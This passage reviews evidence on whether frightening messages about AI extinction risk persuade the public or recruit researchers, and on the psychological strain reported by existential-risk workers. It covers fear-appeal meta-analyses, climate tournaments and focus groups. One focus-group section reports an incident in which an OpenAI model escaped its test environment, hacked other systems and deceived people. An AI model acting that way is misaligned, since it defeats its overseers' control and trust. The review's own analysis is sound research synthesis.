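Most of these experiments compare a frightening message with a mild one or with no message. A campaigner who already plans to say that AI could kill everyone would learn more from a comparison of moderately frightening and very frightening messages.

Tannenbaum and colleagues compared moderate-fear and high-fear messages in 21 samples from experiments with at least three levels of fear. The difference was −0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24. The result supports neither the older theory that people tune out a message that scares them too much nor the rival theory that more fear is always better. Once a message is moderately frightening, more extreme content seems to add little, though the interval allows for a modest benefit or a modest harm. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the most extreme messages had scared people more, because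 most fear-appeal studies don't measure how afraid participants feel.

People who work on existential risk may read about and discuss extinction every day for years. Three small experiments in the same dataset compared single with repeated exposure to fear messages, and in all three the results got worse with repetition.

| Experiment | One exposure | More exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz (1969) | 0.37 | 0.10 |
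| Kirscht and Haefner (1973) | 0.22 | 0.06 after two, −0.10 after three |
| Skilbeck and colleagues (1977) | −0.99 | −1.23 |

None of these comparisons had more than 60 people, and if repetition made no difference, all three would show this pattern by chance about one time in eight. The pattern therefore justifies little more than running a larger experiment. It is consistent with the worry that repeated alarm loses its effect or exhausts people, which experiments with one-off messages can't test.

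The effect may also depend on whom the message threatens. In a 1965 experiment with men, Powell found that a threat to the listener's family had an effect of 0.84 on attitudes, a threat to the listener himself −0.52, and a threat to the nation 0.01. These figures are very rough because each comparison included fewer than 30 men. Still, they fit the experience of the commenter on Yudkowsky's post who was motivated by the danger to family and friends.

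### Gloom in 63 countries

Climate change resembles existential risk more closely than tetanus does, because no individual can remove the danger alone. Fear appeals also seem to work less well for climate change. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.06 for messages about the environment and society, compared with 0.55 for cancer and 0.52 for a group that included vaccines and other diseases. One plausible reason is that a person can respond to a cancer warning by having a suspicious mole checked, but can't stop climate change alone.

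The 63-country tournament run by Vlasceanu and colleagues was a much larger test. In the gloomy intervention, participants read an illustrated text saying that climate change was happening faster than scientists had thought, and that readers whose fears were mostly about polar bears and rising seas were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". They rated their emotions before and after reading it.

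This gloomy text was the most effective intervention only for sharing, the easiest action, where it raised willingness by 12.1%. People agreed to share a short tip about eating less meat and dairy, which takes seconds to post. The best intervention for belief in climate change made the problem feel closer to home and raised belief by 2.3%. Policy support rose most, by 2.6%, when people were asked to write a letter to a child who would read it as an adult.

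The tree-planting task was harder. Participants searched pages of 60 numbers each and could stop at any time without penalty. No intervention increased planting, and the gloomy text was one of several that seemed to reduce it.

Harm was easier to detect than benefit in this task because 53% of the control group completed all eight pages and couldn't have done more. When the researchers adjusted for how long each intervention took, five appeared to increase planting, including a one-sentence statement that 99% of climate scientists agree, but the gloomy text did not. A short, dry fact may have increased effort more than a frightening account, but this analysis was exploratory and the result needs to be tested separately.

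The gloomy text made sceptics more willing to share the tip, but it reduced support for climate policy among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate, up to about 65 out of 100. That matters to anyone who hopes to win over a doubtful legislator with a gloomy message. The finding is less secure than the main results, because Vlasceanu and colleagues estimated people's initial beliefs from answers they gave after the intervention. Average belief was also about 86, so the study had few sceptics.

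The researchers suggest that frightening people about such a large problem may have made planting a few trees seem futile, which Witte would call low response efficacy. Or people who had agreed to share something may have felt they had done their part. Those who agreed to share also planted more trees in every condition, which is some evidence against this second explanation but doesn't rule it out, since keen people tend to do more of both.

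Another intervention focused almost entirely on efficacy, describing successful collective action such as the agreement to protect the ozone layer and protests that led American states to build charging stations for electric cars. It increased belief and policy support among some groups, but it didn't increase tree planting either. No intervention was designed to combine strong fear with strong efficacy, the combination recommended in Witte's model.

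Experts were poor at predicting these results. In a linked study, behavioural scientists and members of the public forecast how the interventions would affect American participants. The scientists did better than the public on belief and policy support, but neither group predicted the effects on tree planting as well as simple rules such as assuming nothing would work. Campaigners who are sure that their tone gets people to act should probably be less confident. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a later tournament study, found that telling people their carbon footprint did not change behaviour, although BP had promoted footprint calculators and large environmental bodies still recommend them.

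### Letters from 2050

In most of these experiments, the dramatic message also contains more information about the danger than the control group receives. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to testing framing alone. American parents read about two possible versions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had done little. A control group read about both in a neutral policy report. The other parents read the same content in AI-written letters in the voice of someone living in 2050, either a stranger or their own child, whose name, age and location they had supplied.

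The letters made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050 but had no detectable effect on their support for a package of climate policies, which was within 0.05 points of the control group's on a seven-point scale. Each parent could also donate a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. Readers of the letters were three or four percentage points more likely to donate, but the difference could easily be chance, since the data are consistent with anything from a two-point fall to a rise of about ten points. A letter from a parent's own child did no better than one from a stranger.

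Raising parents' empathy didn't raise their support for the policies, even though parents who felt more empathy tended to support them more. One possible explanation comes from an unplanned analysis. The letters made the good future seem better and the bad future worse, but they also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's. If that result holds up, a moving story can make people care more about an outcome while making it seem less likely. That would be a concern for Soares and Ladish, who both want people to picture a future worth working for.

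The letters didn't make parents more afraid, more hopeful or more motivated, so this was a test of story and empathy more than of fear. The comparison is also flawed because the researchers analysed only parents who had opened both scenarios, as they had planned from the start. That left 659 in the control group, 515 who had read the stranger's letters and 480 who had read their child's. If the groups began at about the same size, many more people dropped out of the letters than out of the dull report. Those who remained may have been unusually patient or interested, which weakens the protection that random assignment gives against differences between groups. The dropout may also mean that some parents prefer to avoid letters like these, including ones from their own child.

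### From single acts to years of work

These experiments are good evidence of how one message affects one decision soon afterwards. Of the 244 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues could classify by delay, 194 had outcomes measured on the day people saw the message. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.43 when they recommended something people do once, such as getting vaccinated, and 0.21 when they recommended something people must keep doing, such as exercising. A career in AI safety also requires people to keep going, and it demands far more of them than exercise does.

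In the 27 samples that measured outcomes more than two weeks after the message, fear appeals had effects at least as large as in the samples that measured them the same day. These were different experiments on different subjects, so they don't prove that the effect lasts, but there is no sign that it always disappears by the next day. Fear appeals also worked about equally well on people who were already doing what the message recommended (effect size 0.34) and on people who weren't (0.30).

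A 1984 experiment on breast self-examination by Siero and colleagues may be the closest of these studies to sustained work. About 80% of the women already examined themselves regularly. The more frightening message had an effect of 0.24 on the 269 women's behavior, measured more than two weeks later. So fear can probably strengthen a useful habit in people who already have it. But a self-examination takes a few minutes and follows a known procedure, while alignment research may call for months of careful thought about a problem that nobody knows how to solve. An experiment that counts examinations or pages of numbers can't show whether fear helps or harms such thinking.

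Researchers could test directly how dramatic framing affects careers. They could randomly assign people entering an AI safety training programme to a dramatic or a sober version of the same opening talk, then check five years later who was still doing useful work. They would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share still doing useful work. Recruiting nearly 800 newcomers to a small field would take years, and during the five-year follow-up the participants would hear hundreds of other things about AI, some much more frightening than the talk.

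## Experiments on messages about AI risk

No such trial seems to exist yet for people entering AI safety, but several groups have tested messages about AI risk on the public. Most compare subjects, such as extinction and unemployment, and only a few compare ways of talking about the same subject.

### Jobs and children against extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which dangers of AI would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. The two lead authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which hopes to mobilise the public behind AI regulation. In October 2025, about a month after Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, the team surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

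They used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, selected at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times on average, which was enough to estimate how the messages compared. People tend to give everything high marks when they rate messages one at a time, and MaxDiff prevents this by making them choose.

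Jobs scored highest, children second and existential risk last. According to the abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but the body of the paper reports that it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. That exception matters for recruiting because students are among the people the field most wants to reach.

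Each round of a MaxDiff test has a winner and a loser, so the scores rank the six themes against each other but don't show how many, if any, would get people to act. Nobody in the test signed or wrote anything. In separate focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the worry to politics, because they often thought it was up to them to retrain. The top theme may therefore produce less action than you would expect from its score.

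The test is also weak evidence about dramatic framing, because a message about jobs and a message about extinction make different claims. Trippenbach and colleagues also varied their tactics, for example by stating a risk, appealing to a consensus or telling a story, and found that the theme mattered more than the tactic. But with only three messages per theme, one weak message can distort a theme's result. A message about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real performed so poorly that it lowered the overall result for the mental health theme.

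Polls support the general finding that extinction is a low priority, even for people who expect it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a survey of 3,008 registered American voters. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. 25% of all voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two. This means about 2 in 27 of those who expected extinction included AI, which, allowing for rounding, is about the same share as among other voters. So convincing more voters that extinction is likely might do very little to make them vote on it.

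### Three explanations for the low score

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why people don't respond to talk of extinction. They draw these from research on other subjects and acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that the same mechanisms operate for AI.

One proposed reason is that people avoid thoughts of death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of mortality makes people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. Trippenbach and colleagues think a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, triggers this defence. They expect that the title will catch the public's attention but that most people will then dismiss it.

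The evidence for the theory is shakier than they imply. In the standard experiment, people write about their own death, do an unrelated task, and then judge the writer of an essay that criticises their country. If the theory is right, they should judge the writer more harshly than a comparison group does. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, ran five studies of this kind and couldn't reproduce the effect. In the first, people who had written about their own death gave the writer an average of 3.55 out of 7, and the comparison group gave 3.56.

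Some of that comparison group had written about all human life suddenly ending, which is much closer to the book's title. Their responses didn't differ reliably from those of people who had written about dental pain. In one secondary analysis, they were harsher on the author than people who had written about their own death, but each group had only about 50 people and the researchers made many comparisons, so this could easily be chance.

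Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, pooled 64 results on the related prediction that reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations, but estimates corrected for unpublished failures and flexible analysis ranged from −0.36 to 0.15. *Crisis conformity as affiliation defense under mortality salience* mentions an argument by the theory's defenders that one critical analysis risked missing a real effect.

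Even if the theory is right, it doesn't easily explain the Seismic result. Warnings about cancer also remind people of death, yet they were among the most effective fear appeals in Bigsby and Albarracín's review.

Trippenbach and colleagues also blame people's poor grasp of exponential growth, which they think makes a scenario like *AI 2027* feel unrealistic. This bias is well established, but its size depends on how the growth is described. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) asked people to estimate the spread of a disease. When told that cases grew by 26% a day, 90% of people underestimated the result, and the median guess was 15,000 cases when the right answer was about a million. When told that cases doubled every three days, which is the same growth rate, 67% underestimated the result and the median guess was 256,000.

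A short explanation can also help. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) describes an experiment from March 2020 in which some Americans were reminded that the virus was spreading faster each day and that cases were doubling every three days. They had a more accurate idea of the growth than people who weren't reminded, and supported social distancing more. In another of the paper's experiments, everyone received the same figures, but some people had to work out the future number of cases in three-day steps. Their final estimates were 173% higher than the others', and they too were more supportive of restrictions.

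Someone warning about AI could do the same by saying how quickly its abilities double. This might work less well, since Lammers and colleagues suspect that people were unusually ready to learn about a virus that threatened their families and filled the news. The bias probably explains little of the MaxDiff result, because readers don't need to extrapolate a curve to understand the claim that AI could kill everyone.

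The best-supported of the three explanations is that people engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about themselves in a future they haven't experienced. In one trial, 1,007 people were given a future in which they had waited 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to medical training. In the other, 894 people were given one in which a cyberattack on satellites disrupted their daily lives.

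Writing a personal story made the danger feel closer than reading an expert-written story on the same topic did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first trial and 0.38 in the second. The effects on policy attitudes were less consistent. Support for protecting satellites rose by 0.54, but support for science funding rose by 0.16. That second rise was only 0.10 when compared with people who had used the system to write about something irrelevant, which could be chance. The effects were generally larger among people who knew little about the subject. Neither trial was about AI risk, and it's harder to write about your own life after human extinction than about a delayed appointment.

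Another, simpler explanation is that many people think other problems matter more. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of the public agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction and 26% disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36% said that other priorities were more important, often naming climate change. They may be wrong, but their disagreement need not come from avoiding thoughts of death.

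### An hour with the argument

People may respond differently when they hear the reasoning behind a title. At the Harvard event in March 2026, Soares presented his case for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for another 35, raising counterarguments gathered from colleagues and people in AI safety, before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares found that the average estimate of the risk was about six percentage points higher afterwards. The share who agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

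| Had heard of the argument before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Familiarity wasn't significantly related to people's initial estimates, so different starting points don't explain why the newcomers changed theirs. They probably did so because the argument was new to them. People who already know an argument shouldn't change their minds when they hear it again, so the experts' unchanged estimates don't show that they found it weak. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their estimates, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, which seems a lot for an hour's discussion.

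The survey had no control group and no follow-up, so nobody knows how much of the change came from the talk or whether it lasted. Of the 129 people who answered the first survey, 40 are missing from the second, and some of them may have left because they disliked what they heard. Those who stayed may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous. The speaker co-wrote both the study and the book, and the study's other author was his interviewer. They did report the experts' slight fall, even though it didn't support their case.

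The size of the change is uncertain too. People chose from seven ranges, and the researchers used the midpoint of each. Someone who moved from 59% to 61% would count as moving 20 points, from 50% to 70%.

Answers to this kind of question change even when people hear nothing important. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, members of the American public estimated the risk from AI before and after reading one of eleven short arguments. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. At Harvard, 33% raised their estimate and 7% lowered it. This much more lopsided result makes it less likely that the Harvard change was only noise, though the two audiences were very different.

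One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the worst at raising respondents' estimates, yet they rated it the third most compelling. This poll was informal, but it is a reason for caution about the Seismic test, in which people also judged how compelling messages were. People may not know which messages change their minds, let alone which would get them to act.

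In an earlier, much smaller round, AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument. In that round, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. Kestin raised counterarguments at Harvard too, but estimates still went up, perhaps because Soares was there to answer them. A commenter on the AI Impacts poll suggested adding a reply to each counterargument to see whether the direction changed again. That would be useful to test because a campaigner on television can usually reply to objections, while someone writing a book has to guess them in advance.

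### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

If critics are right that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already does, a dramatic warning could do harm even when it succeeds. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested the critics' claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits. A control group saw none.

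The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They had no consistent effect on concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, the rating rose by 0.11, which could be chance. People consistently thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

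This is good evidence that individual readers can worry about both. But the critics are also concerned with how editors, funders and legislators divide their limited space, money and time, which an experiment with headlines can't measure. A committee that holds its only AI hearing of the year on extinction can't hold one on biased hiring software, even if every member becomes more worried about both.

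### Changing the tone

Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the style stayed the same while the subject changed. A test of dramatic framing has to vary the style and keep the subject constant.

Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment that came fairly close to testing this report's question. It was conducted for an Oxford master's degree with 1,200 Americans. Three groups read an article explaining that AI was advancing rapidly and could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One version was frightening, one was hopeful, and one moved from fear to hope. A fourth group served as a control.

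The frightening article raised estimates of existential risk the most. Among its readers, 9% called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The article also produced the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles increased support for regulating AI. The hopeful one increased it slightly more than the others, though the differences between the three could be due to chance. Readers found the frightening article less credible than the others.

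Fear therefore seems to raise alarm, and perhaps support for drastic measures, but it is not clearly better than hope at winning support for ordinary regulation. The articles also differed in more than tone. The hopeful one described promising efforts to reduce the risk, so its readers also learned that something might work. This kind of response efficacy mattered in the health experiments, and it could explain the regulation result even if hope itself had no effect. Johanna used only one article for each tone and warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

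In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) kept the content much more constant. They had 718 people in the United States read one of two versions of explanatory articles about AI. One version used human terms, saying for instance that nobody fully understands how AI models "think", while the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording made no substantial difference to people's views on several questions, including whether humans might lose control of AI and whether safety testing works.

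Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and their views did change. So the information and arguments affected readers' views, but the wording alone did not. Human-sounding language isn't the same as drama, and both versions were neutral explainers, so frightening language might have had more effect. Hou and colleagues also point out that small effects could build up over years of reading. Still, their result is a reason to doubt that a doom-laden article's effects come from its tone.

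Concrete detail may matter more than emotional wording. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an honours project led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about one of several AI risks. Each story had two versions, one that followed a single victim and one that gave statistics. Both versions increased concern, but the single-victim stories increased it more, apparently because people found them more vivid.

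Most of the risks were far short of extinction, such as deepfakes and biased facial recognition. But the most compelling story was a fictional one about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to make a future catastrophe feel real. It seems to conflict with the Seismic test, in which storytelling did poorly, although the messages in that test were one line long, which leaves little room for a story.

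Real events may help more than either. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which American liberals and conservatives reacted to scripts about AI risk. The July script supported its warnings of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The August script instead described an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its restricted test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Many participants were horrified, and catastrophes that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

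Engagious gives no figures, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by adding an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. But the weak response to famous names fits the AI Impacts poll, where an argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising people's estimates. Engagious also found in July that people supported six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Campaigners who only need votes for those measures may not have to convince anyone that extinction is likely.

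### A message for a few people

Trippenbach and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They want campaigners to start with people's concerns about jobs, children and relationships, and then turn those concerns into rules that also reduce catastrophic risks, such as independent audits and safety tests before release. They admit that the campaign might stall after winning only age limits for chatbots. Such a campaign also wouldn't give an engineer much reason to take up alignment research, since someone worried about jobs could reasonably study retraining schemes instead.

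In a footnote, they say that people in AI safety may find their results counterintuitive, because early warnings of mortal danger moved those people to act. They think the existing AI safety community is unusual in being able to engage with messages about death and remain effective, and that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of it. The claim about the wider population is too strong, since over a quarter of American voters already think extinction by AI is likely, and the newcomers at Harvard were the people most affected by the argument.

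But if the first part is right, a message that fails with the public could still be the best one for recruiting. Suppose an extinction message and a jobs message each reach a million people. The extinction message leads 100 of them to retrain for AI safety work and has no effect on anyone else, while the jobs message persuades 300,000 to sign a petition and nobody to retrain. MaxDiff averages over everyone, so it would rank the extinction message last, even though a recruiter should choose that message.

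The community's own history can't establish that this happens. Its members are largely people whom the warnings moved, though some came because of a funny novel about a boy wizard. They will tend to remember the warnings as effective, and the people a calmer account might have attracted aren't there to disagree. Trippenbach and colleagues also offer no evidence that people in the field stay effective while thinking about extinction.

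Participants in Johanna's experiment reported whether they intended to read more about the risk or discuss it in the next six months, which is the outcome most relevant to recruiting. Both the frightening article and the hopeful one slightly increased these intentions. If that holds for people who might join the field, recruiters can tell them plainly that AI could cause human extinction without trying to terrify them.

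A training programme could test fairly cheaply how dramatic framing affects applications. It could write two adverts that make the same claim about extinction, one dramatic and one sober, and show each to a random half of the same mailing list. Assessors who don't know which advert an applicant saw would then count the strong applications. A book has to use the same title for every audience, and the evidence that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts off voters and legislators is too weak to conclude that Yudkowsky and Soares chose the title badly.

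## What people who work on existential risk report

Nobody has randomly assigned people who work on existential risk to take a dramatic or a sober view of their work, so most of what we know about them comes from their own accounts. In 2026 Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes psychological tools, invited readers of the EA Forum to take an anonymous survey about the psychological challenges of working on high-impact problems. Its founder, Spencer Greenberg, discussed the results that June with Luisa Rodriguez on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers tackling the world's most pressing problems.

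### Strain without illness

About 60 to 110 people answered each question. The number varied because some questions were optional and some people didn't finish the survey. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in the field for less than ten years. Some worked on animal welfare or other causes rather than existential risk.

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
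| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Being at least moderately less effective because of such problems | 52% |
| Having considered cutting back or leaving because of them | 45% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Depression or hopelessness | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

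The median respondent ticked six problems from a list, but very few respondents seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. Greenberg concludes that most people in the field find the work hard without being ill.

The most common problems are ones an ambitious young lawyer might also report. Fear of death, the item closest to extinction, was the least common of those Greenberg mentioned, and only about 9% of respondents brought it up when asked to describe their difficulties in their own words. That is a little surprising if dread of extinction is what wears people out. But the stakes can also cause the ordinary complaints. One respondent almost never felt finished for the day, because the world will always need more help than anyone can give.

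Rodriguez (2026) reports approximately 80 respondents in a written summary. Even a random sample of that size would leave most of these percentages uncertain by about ten points either way, and this sample wasn't random. The invitation said what the survey was about, and someone with burnout has more reason to spend ten minutes on it than someone who feels fine. If people with burnout were three times as likely to respond, a true rate of 32% would appear as 59% in the results. A couple of respondents also complained that they had no way to say the work had improved their mental health. The survey is therefore good evidence that many people in the field are struggling, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of their share.

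### An early high, then alarm

Rodriguez told Greenberg that she felt a high when she first believed in existential risk. She had learned something important that few people took seriously, she had a chance to help, and the ideas were enjoyable, "almost like a good sci-fi novel". She finds this awkward to admit, but therapists who treat people in the field told her the feeling was common. Greenberg wasn't surprised, since knowledge that seems to matter to the fate of the world is attractive in any field and can bring meaning and a community.

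According to the therapists, many people later slip into a chronic, low-grade state of emergency. They check the news compulsively and feel that they can't slow down. If this sequence is typical, a dramatic story may recruit people effectively and then wear them out. But each person answered the survey only once, so it can't show whether the people who felt the biggest high became the most alarmed.

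Rodriguez also traces part of her guilt to a belief that she might be one of the few people who can make a difference. She calls this "a bit of a saviour complex" and thinks a few extra hours of her work each week realistically won't decide anything. This is difficult for her because 80,000 Hours encourages people to be ambitious, and she suspects that this encouragement feeds the guilt. Greenberg didn't recommend trying to feel less special. Feeling unable to make any difference might relieve someone's guilt, but it might also lead them to stop trying.

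His main advice concerns fear, which he thinks prepares people for short bursts of drastic action and harms them if it stays on. He compares the work to training for the Olympics, where athletes who care only about winning still take days off. He also borrows a thought experiment from the psychiatrist David Burns, in which you have a magic dial that sets how much of an emotion you feel. Rodriguez had just said that constant fear still seemed to her the correct response to the facts. Offered the dial, she said at once that she would turn her fear down to much nearer zero, though not all the way. (Soares's *Replacing Guilt* essays give similar advice about grimness.)

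Greenberg thinks that following every piece of AI news keeps people afraid. A friend of his is terrified of flying but flies regularly. The friend checks the forecast obsessively and cancels if the weather looks doubtful. He learns from each safe flight that flying is safe if you check the weather, so he never gets used to it. Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of the time, a frightening article only reminds people of a danger they already knew about. He reads one news story a day, and suggests that people who need to follow AI closely pick a few trusted sources and ignore the rest.

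Greenberg also distinguishes "clean fuel" from "dirty fuel", terms he credits to Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast. Dirty fuel means driving yourself with guilt and harsh self-criticism, and clean fuel means motives such as curiosity, good company or pleasure in getting better at something. He admits that dirty fuel often works, and that people who have always relied on it are afraid to give it up. He suggests trying other motives on small tasks first. He objects to dirty fuel because it is psychologically harmful and may lead to burnout. One respondent described swinging between frantic work and being "deeply burnt out and procrastinating".

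In his book, Greenberg treats what a person achieves as the product of hours worked, output per hour, and the importance of the task. Fear can easily increase hours while reducing output per hour. Someone frightened into working 60 hours a week instead of 45 gets less done if their output per hour falls by more than a quarter. The survey didn't measure output, so nobody knows how often this happens.

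Greenberg's advice is sensible, but it comes mostly from general psychology, and he was promoting his book, released the same day as the episode. His comparison with athletes also leaves out deadlines. An Olympic runner usually hopes to race again, while someone who expects superhuman AI in two years may think the current effort is the only one there will be.

Respondents who had tried therapy, medication or talking to friends and family were especially likely to say it had helped them most. Many would advise newcomers to work at a sustainable pace, have friends outside the field, and get help at the first signs of burnout. Some said they became less anxious once they began working on the problem. This fits Witte's model of fear appeals, in which a threat does less harm to people who can do something about it. But people who stayed just as anxious after starting work may have quit, which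 would make them less likely to see the survey.

### The stakes or the job market

In August 2026 an EA Forum post cited Greenberg's figures as evidence that AI safety has a serious mental health problem, and readers disagreed about the cause. Bene, a commenter from outside the field, questioned whether the work is unusually harmful and compared the figures with studies of early-career academics.

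| Problem | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 68% | 78% of PhD students ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% had frequent imposter thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% | 17% or 39% had symptoms of a disorder, depending on the study |
| Depression or hopelessness | 29% | 24% or 27% had symptoms of depression, depending on the study |
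| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely or very severely lonely, during the pandemic |
| Considered leaving | 45% (or cutting back) | 51% of postdocs, because of work-related mental health concerns |

Bene thinks people in AI safety may like to believe they suffer because their work is so important. A more ordinary explanation is that the field, like universities, has long hours, weak boundaries, competition for status and uncertain careers. If so, AI safety could borrow remedies universities have already tried.

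The comparison is rough because Bene had a language model find the studies, and the studies used different questions. For example, "frequent imposter thoughts" is a stricter test than ticking a box for imposter syndrome. The fairest comparison would use clinical questionnaires. In a pooled analysis of nine studies of PhD students, 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression and 17% of anxiety, while Greenberg says very few of his respondents had either disorder. By that measure, people who work on the world's biggest problems may be healthier than PhD students. However, Greenberg gave no percentage, and a questionnaire that detects symptoms will flag more people than one meant to identify a disorder.

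Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. Academia is notorious for bad pay, too many PhDs and insecure jobs, while AI safety is comparatively well funded. If people in AI safety are just as distressed without those pressures, the commenter argued, there must be another cause, and the obvious candidate is the risk of catastrophe.

Bene replied that AI safety does have insecure jobs. By one estimate, which is probably too low, AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, while training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026. Many fellowships last at most three to five months, after which people have to apply for something else. Postdoc contracts, by comparison, tend to last for years. MATS, a prominent research fellowship, has recently accepted 4–7% of applicants. In one MATS cohort of 18 people, about three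 were unemployed five months after their funding extension ended.

This counters the claim that AI safety lacks academia's pressures, but it doesn't show that those pressures cause the strain. Bene points out that nobody seems to know how many people in AI safety have stable jobs.

People who treat or coach AI safety workers tend to attribute the workers' distress to the stakes. *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, by a psychotherapist, argues that patients' problems arise because AI safety is not an ordinary field. *Knowing too much alone*, by a coach, describes clients who can't tell friends what is bothering them without explaining alignment for 20 minutes. The coach compares them to climate scientists with "pre-traumatic stress", which is distress about a disaster that hasn't happened yet. The coach knows of no study of this in AI safety workers, and acknowledges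 having a professional interest and possibly a biased sample.

The survey *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI Safety folk often or sometimes feel lonely or disconnected* covered 37 people, 20 of whom hoped to work in AI safety but didn't yet. Some respondents may have felt lonely because their friends don't worry about AI, because they hadn't found a job, or because most of the field is on another continent.

*Burnout, depression, and AI safety* offers another explanation, that burnout in the field usually comes from a lack of hope rather than overwork. Greenberg's figures don't fit this well, since 59% of his respondents reported burnout but only 29% reported depression or hopelessness. At least half of those with burnout therefore didn't report hopelessness. His survey also covered causes other than AI, so hopelessness might matter more among people who work only on AI.

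A third view in the August exchange was that high stakes produce both the motivation and the stress. People who believe they have a rare chance to prevent a catastrophe change careers and work hard, and the same belief makes them anxious. If that is right, the 52% who said their difficulties made them less effective were describing only the harm from this belief. Some of them might do less if they stopped believing the work was so important, even if they felt much better.

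The three explanations predict different results, so researchers could test them.

| Comparison | If the stakes cause the strain | If the job market does | If the stakes cause both strain and effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety staff with permanent jobs and those on short contracts | Similar strain | Less strain in permanent jobs | Similar strain |
| AI safety fellows and other AI researchers on equally short contracts | More strain in AI safety | Similar strain | More strain and more effort in AI safety |
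| The same person before and after raising their estimate of the risk | Strain rises | No change | Strain and effort both rise |

Each comparison would need a larger survey than Greenberg's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between burnout rates of 59% and 45%, researchers would need about 200 people in each group. Greenberg could start by comparing his respondents who work on AI with those who work on animal welfare, who worry about enormous suffering but not usually about everyone dying. He gave no breakdown by cause in the interview.

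The explanations may all be partly right. Losing a fellowship is hard even if you only needed the money, and probably harder if you thought it was your chance to help save the world.

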